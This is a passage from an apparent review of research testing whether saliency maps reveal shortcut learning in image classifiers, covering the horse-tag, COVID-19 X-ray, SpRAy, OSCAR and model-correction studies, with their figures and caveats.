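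Of the studies with human users, this one most closely resembles the hospital tag problem. The maps highlighted the spurious signal, and the viewers had the medical training to see that it was irrelevant, but they still did not recover the lost accuracy. Better saliency methods alone would therefore not solve this.

When a model is sound, saliency maps usually help people little more than its predictions alone. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review also covers a survey of 97 clinicians who rated Grad-CAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. Ratings like these don't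 show that the maps improve decisions, and Chu's participants found even random maps fairly reasonable.

Studies of skin cancer diagnosis have given mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), a model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations brought no significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's own, so the gain may not carry over to plain heat maps.

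### Comparing two models

People did much better when they could compare explanations of two models. Ribeiro and colleagues also showed people LIME's explanations of their two newsgroup classifiers and asked which would generalise better. Chu and colleagues report that people identified the better classifier 90% of the time. Alqaraawi and colleagues object that nobody was asked to choose without explanations, so it isn't clear how much LIME contributed.

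The task was also easier than judging a single image classifier. The explanations were words, and a person can see at once that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Participants could compare two models, whereas the people testing dog classifiers had to decide on their own how strange a map must look before they should worry.

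## Models trained on real data

The best-known successes of saliency maps involve spurious signals that nobody had planted. Researchers studied models trained on ordinary photographs and X-rays, noticed highlights in strange places, and confirmed by experiment that the models relied on the highlighted content. These cases show that saliency maps can reveal a signal nobody expected, but it is much harder to say how often they do.

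### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique for classifying images. Both recognised horses very accurately.

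For the same horse photograph, the network's LRP map marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map mainly marked the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such text.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits show, independently of LRP, that the classifier relies on the tag. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

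This is a real discovery, but it was easy in some respects because the tag is compact, legible and far from the horse, and the second classifier's map offered a comparison. The classifier that relied on the tag wasn't a neural network, so the case provides little evidence about the methods that fail on deep networks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also drew maps for a network that plays the Atari game Pinball. After the network had trained for a long time, the maps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw that this was because the network was nudging the virtual table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch. On a real machine, a few strong nudges would end the turn.

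### Sorting the maps into groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) so that a person can examine a few clusters of similar maps instead of thousands of individual maps. SpRAy shrinks all the maps of one class to the same small size, measures how similar each pair is, and looks for clusters.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the calculation. One possible measure of the similarity between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

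$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. These numbers form a matrix $S$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the clusters can be read from the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

In an example with four maps, two mark a horse and two mark a tag. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs, and $S$ leaves out each map's similarity to itself. Every row of $S$ then adds up to 1, and the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The large jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.2 is (1, 1, −1, −1), and maps whose entries have the same sign belong to the same cluster.

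SpRAy grouped the Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horse photographs into four clusters. The maps in one cluster marked a horse and rider, and those in another marked wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the other two marked the source tag, one cluster for portrait photographs and the other for landscape ones.

The tag needed two clusters because SpRAy compares maps by position. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a watermark whose position varies between images would probably end up in several clusters. Each cluster would be smaller and easier to overlook.

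SpRAy also led to the discovery that the neural network had learned to use padding to identify aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the software filled in the borders of other photographs, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used the padding. A large gap in the eigenvalues for the aeroplane class drew their attention to the clusters, and they then found that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

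The aeroplane case is better evidence for saliency maps than the horse tag, because it involves a neural network and a signal that nobody suspected. It is also evidence against looking at maps one at a time, since experts who did so missed the signal.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applied SpRAy to the much larger ImageNet and to handwritten digits with a planted colour. On the digits, the maps split clearly into groups when the model had learned the colour.

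### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to find out what the networks had learned.

The training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from websites and figures in scientific papers, while the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

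DeGrave and colleagues first tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and predictive performance fell by half. Simpler models lost as much, so the size of the network wasn't the cause. The loss remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish cases where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset.

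The maps came from Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images, in this case X-rays without COVID-19 from the training set. These baselines contain text and other marks, so even a black corner can get a nonzero score, which it could not with a black baseline.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right. These letters looked different in the two sources. The maps also highlighted arrows from published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one X-ray of a patient with COVID-19, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

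DeGrave and colleagues then trained two image generators, one to make an X-ray without COVID-19 look like one with it and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the lungs, but they also often added or removed the letters and altered the image borders. The classifiers' diagnoses reliably changed for the altered images. This supports the findings from the maps only indirectly, because the generators learned how the two sources differ rather than what the classifiers use, and they changed many things at once.

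In the most convincing check, the researchers changed one thing at a time. They swapped the letters between two X-rays, and in another X-ray they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images. The table shows how each change affected the network's predicted odds of COVID-19.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-ray gets the letters from the other one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
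| X-ray without COVID-19 gets the letters from the COVID-19 one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 |

For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, no random patch had a larger effect than the first edit, and only four did for each of the other two edits. The effects are large, but these are individual examples.

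The external test on Spanish X-rays revealed a problem, the maps suggested where to look, and the edits confirmed it. The external test alone could have missed part of the problem. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training data and the external data, a network can use it and still do well on the external test.

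The researchers could also find the letters without the maps. When they averaged all the X-rays from each source, they could see the differences in the letters and borders without using any network. An earlier study had found that pneumonia classifiers use text on X-rays, so a careful researcher would already have suspected the letters.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searches X-ray collections for shortcuts without using saliency maps. It uses networks that are each designed to respond to one kind of shortcut, and checks whether they can tell the COVID-19 images from the others. Networks could tell them apart by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A heat map would be a poor way to discover shortcuts based on sharpness or contrast,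 as it is with blur.

### Signals that nobody found

Successes like these don't show how reliable saliency maps are. A team that finds a tag in the corner can publish the finding, but one that sees nothing odd in its maps and releases the model usually has nothing to publish, whether or not the model relies on a tag. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many spurious signals the same inspections missed.

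The aeroplane padding is a rare case of a missed shortcut being discovered, and the same researchers found it only because they tried a second method. Their network may contain a third shortcut that neither method revealed. Published discoveries also tend to involve signals that a heat map shows well, such as text in a corner. If maps are bad at revealing blur or contrast, as the experiments with planted signals suggest, few shortcuts of that kind will be published, however common they are.

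### Comparing maps with a radiologist's outlines

Saliency maps can also be tested on medical images, because a radiologist can outline the diseased area. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) compared eight saliency methods with such annotations on two public sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and one for pneumonia.

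They ranked the pixels by score and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the annotated region ranks above every pixel outside it. A random map's result roughly equals the fraction of the image that the disease covers, so low values are normal for small regions. For comparison, they trained other networks specifically to locate the disease.

| Disease | Eight saliency methods | Network trained to locate it | Methods that failed weight randomization |
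|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 | 5 of 8 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 | 2 of 8 |

Arun and colleagues also compared maps from separately trained networks with the same architecture (repeatability) and with different architectures (reproducibility). Most saliency methods were less consistent than the networks trained to locate disease. Every method failed at least one of the four tests.

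Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well seven saliency methods matched radiologists' outlines of ten conditions, and used other radiologists' agreement with the same outlines as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small areas and complicated shapes, and did better when the network was more confident.

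Even an accurate map may overlap poorly with the disease if the model relies on something else in the image. For a network like DeGrave's that diagnoses COVID-19 from letters in the corner of the X-ray, the map should mark the corner, which has no overlap with the lungs. Similarly, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, and researchers have found networks that use the drain as a shortcut. A map that correctly marked the drain would score badly on overlap with the disease.

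Even a sound model may need only part of the diseased area. Suppose the area covers 1,000 pixels and the network recognises it from 200 of them along the edge. A perfect map would mark only those 200 pixels, so its overlap with the outline (shared area divided by combined area) would be only 0.2. Unlike a network trained on outlines, a classifier isn't trained to mark all 1,000 pixels.

The link between confidence and overlap in Saporta's results fits this explanation, since an unsure network may not have recognised the disease. Maps from two networks may also be inconsistent because the networks use different cues, which would not be a fault in the saliency method. The failures in the weight randomization test are harder to explain without faulting the method.

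Poor overlap, whatever its cause, is a problem for a doctor who wants to know where the disease is. But for an engineer looking for shortcuts, a map that misses the lungs might be the most useful one in the set, because it could show that the model relies on something outside them.

### Averaging over named parts of the image

Several recent methods follow SpRAy in replacing single maps with statistics over many. Hinns and Martens average the scores within named parts of the image, such as "mane" or "hooves", and then compare the parts across a whole class. For a part that covers the set of pixels $M$, the score is

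$$\bar{a} = \left|\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i\right|$$

Another AI model finds the parts from a list of names. An object keeps its name when it moves, so a watermark counts as the same part wherever it appears.

They tested this on photographs of horses and zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. The watermark stood out in the averages once 15% of the zebra pictures in training had one. Accuracy was a less sensitive sign of the problem. When around 25% had a watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without watermarks, but the gap grew to 50 points as watermarks became more common in training.

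This is a good result for a signal that affects few images. However, Hinns and Martens put "watermark" on the list of 12 names themselves. In their other experiments, ChatGPT suggested parts that are typical of the class, and they edited the list. A list of typical zebra parts is unlikely to include a watermark. The method is therefore good at measuring a signal only if someone already suspects it.

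The average can also make an important watermark look unimportant. If half of its pixels score 5 and the other half −5, the average is zero. Hinns and Martens deliberately let positive and negative scores cancel, to favour parts whose pixels have scores of the same sign.

The analysis of an ordinary ImageNet network used Deep Taylor decomposition, whose maps hardly depend on the upper layers. The finding that the eyes matter most for recognising a Chihuahua is therefore less certain than it appears from the statistics. Averaging a hundred maps removes random noise but not an error they all share.

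### Comparing the maps of three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which looks for shortcuts related to a known attribute such as a patient's sex. It requires three models: the one under examination, one trained on the same task with data in which the attribute doesn't predict the label, and one trained to predict the attribute itself.

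OSCAR divides each image into regions and ranks them by their average saliency. It then takes the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one ranking per model. If the examined model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the model that predicts sex, beyond what the balanced model can explain. The measure is a partial correlation:

$$\rho_{TS \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TS} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{TB}^2)(1 - \rho_{SB}^2)}}$$

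where $T$ is the examined model, $S$ the model that predicts sex and $B$ the balanced one. If $T$ and $S$ have a correlation of 0.81 but each has a correlation of 0.9 with $B$, the partial correlation is zero. All three models may simply look at the middle of the picture. If the correlations with $B$ are only 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.75.

The researchers made the training data heavily biased. In photographs of faces, for example, almost all the blond people were women and almost all the others were men. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans. It fell as they added more training images that broke the pattern, which is good evidence that the measure responds to the shortcut.

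Their p-values are less reliable. The main test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but most of the maps came from Grad-CAM, which produces smooth blobs in which neighbouring regions have similar scores. Two unrelated maps can therefore agree by chance more often than the test assumes.

OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the correlation. The researchers used this to weaken the network's signals from those regions and strengthen others. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the combinations of label and sex.

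| Images | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| Faces | Inception v3 | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| Chest X-rays | Inception v3 | 34.6% | 33.4% |

The regions were clearly useful for faces, where shuffled versions did much worse. They hardly helped on X-rays. Signs of a patient's sex are probably spread over much of the chest, and the disease can also appear in different places. The images also have to line up, so that a region contains roughly the same part of the body in each one.

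In August 2026, some of the same researchers extended the idea to shortcuts that differ from image to image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) again uses three models but calculates the correlations separately for each image. It then sorts the images into eight overlapping groups according to which regions seem to belong to the shortcut and which to the task. The researchers tested this on faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions, with deliberately biased training data for each.

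The groups helped to find mistakes. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors. But the method requires attribute labels, and anyone who has them can already count the errors for, say, blond men.

They also covered the supposed shortcut regions to see whether the model became fairer, which they measured by the gap in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute. Covering an eighth of the image, chosen using the group maps, reduced the gap in only three of ten combinations of dataset and network. In one of these three, covering random regions reduced it almost as much (5.7 points compared with 5.9). Covering the regions that belonged to the task usually made the results much worse.

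This is rather weak support for the shortcut maps, perhaps partly because the signal is in more than one place. If a network recognises seabirds by the water, covering an eighth of the picture leaves plenty of water visible. Covering part of a picture also makes it look unnatural, as in other occlusion tests.

Changing the signals inside the network worked better. The researchers weakened the shortcut regions and strengthened the task regions, then recalculated the maps and weakened the remaining shortcut regions four more times. The table gives a vision transformer's accuracy gap in percentage points. The last column gives the gap for the balanced model that the method needs for comparison.

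| Images | Before | After five rounds | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| Chest X-rays | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| Birds | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| Tissue samples | 32 | 25 | 11 |
| Skin lesions | 38 | 32 | 14 |

The gap shrank every time, but the balanced model's gap was smaller in every row. Someone who can train the balanced model could often just use it. The maps are more useful for finding the source of a known bias than for fixing it.

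### Testing SpRAy and the repairs

SpRAy needs neither a named attribute nor a balanced model, so it comes closest to what an engineer needs when the problem is unknown. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a demanding test of it. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, the spurious signal matched the label in 98% of the images, leaving ten exceptions in each class. The asymmetric versions had exceptions in only one class.

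They used SpRAy to label which images contained the signal. The table shows how many labels were correct in the smallest groups, where mistakes matter most.

| Task | Spurious signal | Correct labels in the smallest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square (symmetric) | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling or not (symmetric) | Strength of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
| Cancer in tissue samples (asymmetric) | Colour typical of a hospital | 82% |
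| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% |
| Blond or not (both versions) | Gender | No usable labels |

SpRAy put 30 pictures into that group, and 6 of them (20%) were among the ten real exceptions. An engineer who looked through those 30 pictures would find ten times as many exceptions as in a random 30 from the same class. That may be enough to discover a problem, but it isn't enough to train a corrected model.

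A more serious limitation is that the researchers relied on what they already knew about the signal. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand on plots of the data. They also tried many settings, including different layers of the network, and could recognise a good result because they knew the signal. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat their results.

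Some of the apparent failures may have revealed real shortcuts that nobody had planned. In one set of tissue samples, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that appeared in only one class. It often grouped the pictures of blond people by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these as distractions from the signals they were looking for, but the study didn't test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background colour.

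The study also compared five ways of correcting a model. RR-ClArC uses labels of the spurious signal to find the matching pattern in the network's internal activity, then retrains the network to respond less to it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) works without such labels. It generates edited images that change the network's answer and asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and signal.

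| Task | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (symmetric) | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares (asymmetric) | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling (symmetric) | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Tissue samples (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC made the follicle classifier perform worse than it did without correction. The results are also unstable because the validation data often contained only two exceptions per small group, too few to choose good settings.

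CFKD had the best average in six of the nine dataset versions when the other methods had the true labels. Delzer and Bender count this as a success for explanation methods, but CFKD doesn't use saliency maps. Its teacher judges edited pictures, which are more like DeGrave's generated X-rays than heat maps.

Bender also helped to develop CFKD, and the experiment was run under conditions that favoured it. The teacher was a second network, trained on balanced data, that stood in for a human expert. An engineer who didn't know which shortcut a model had learned would have no such network, and the study didn't test how well people perform as teachers.
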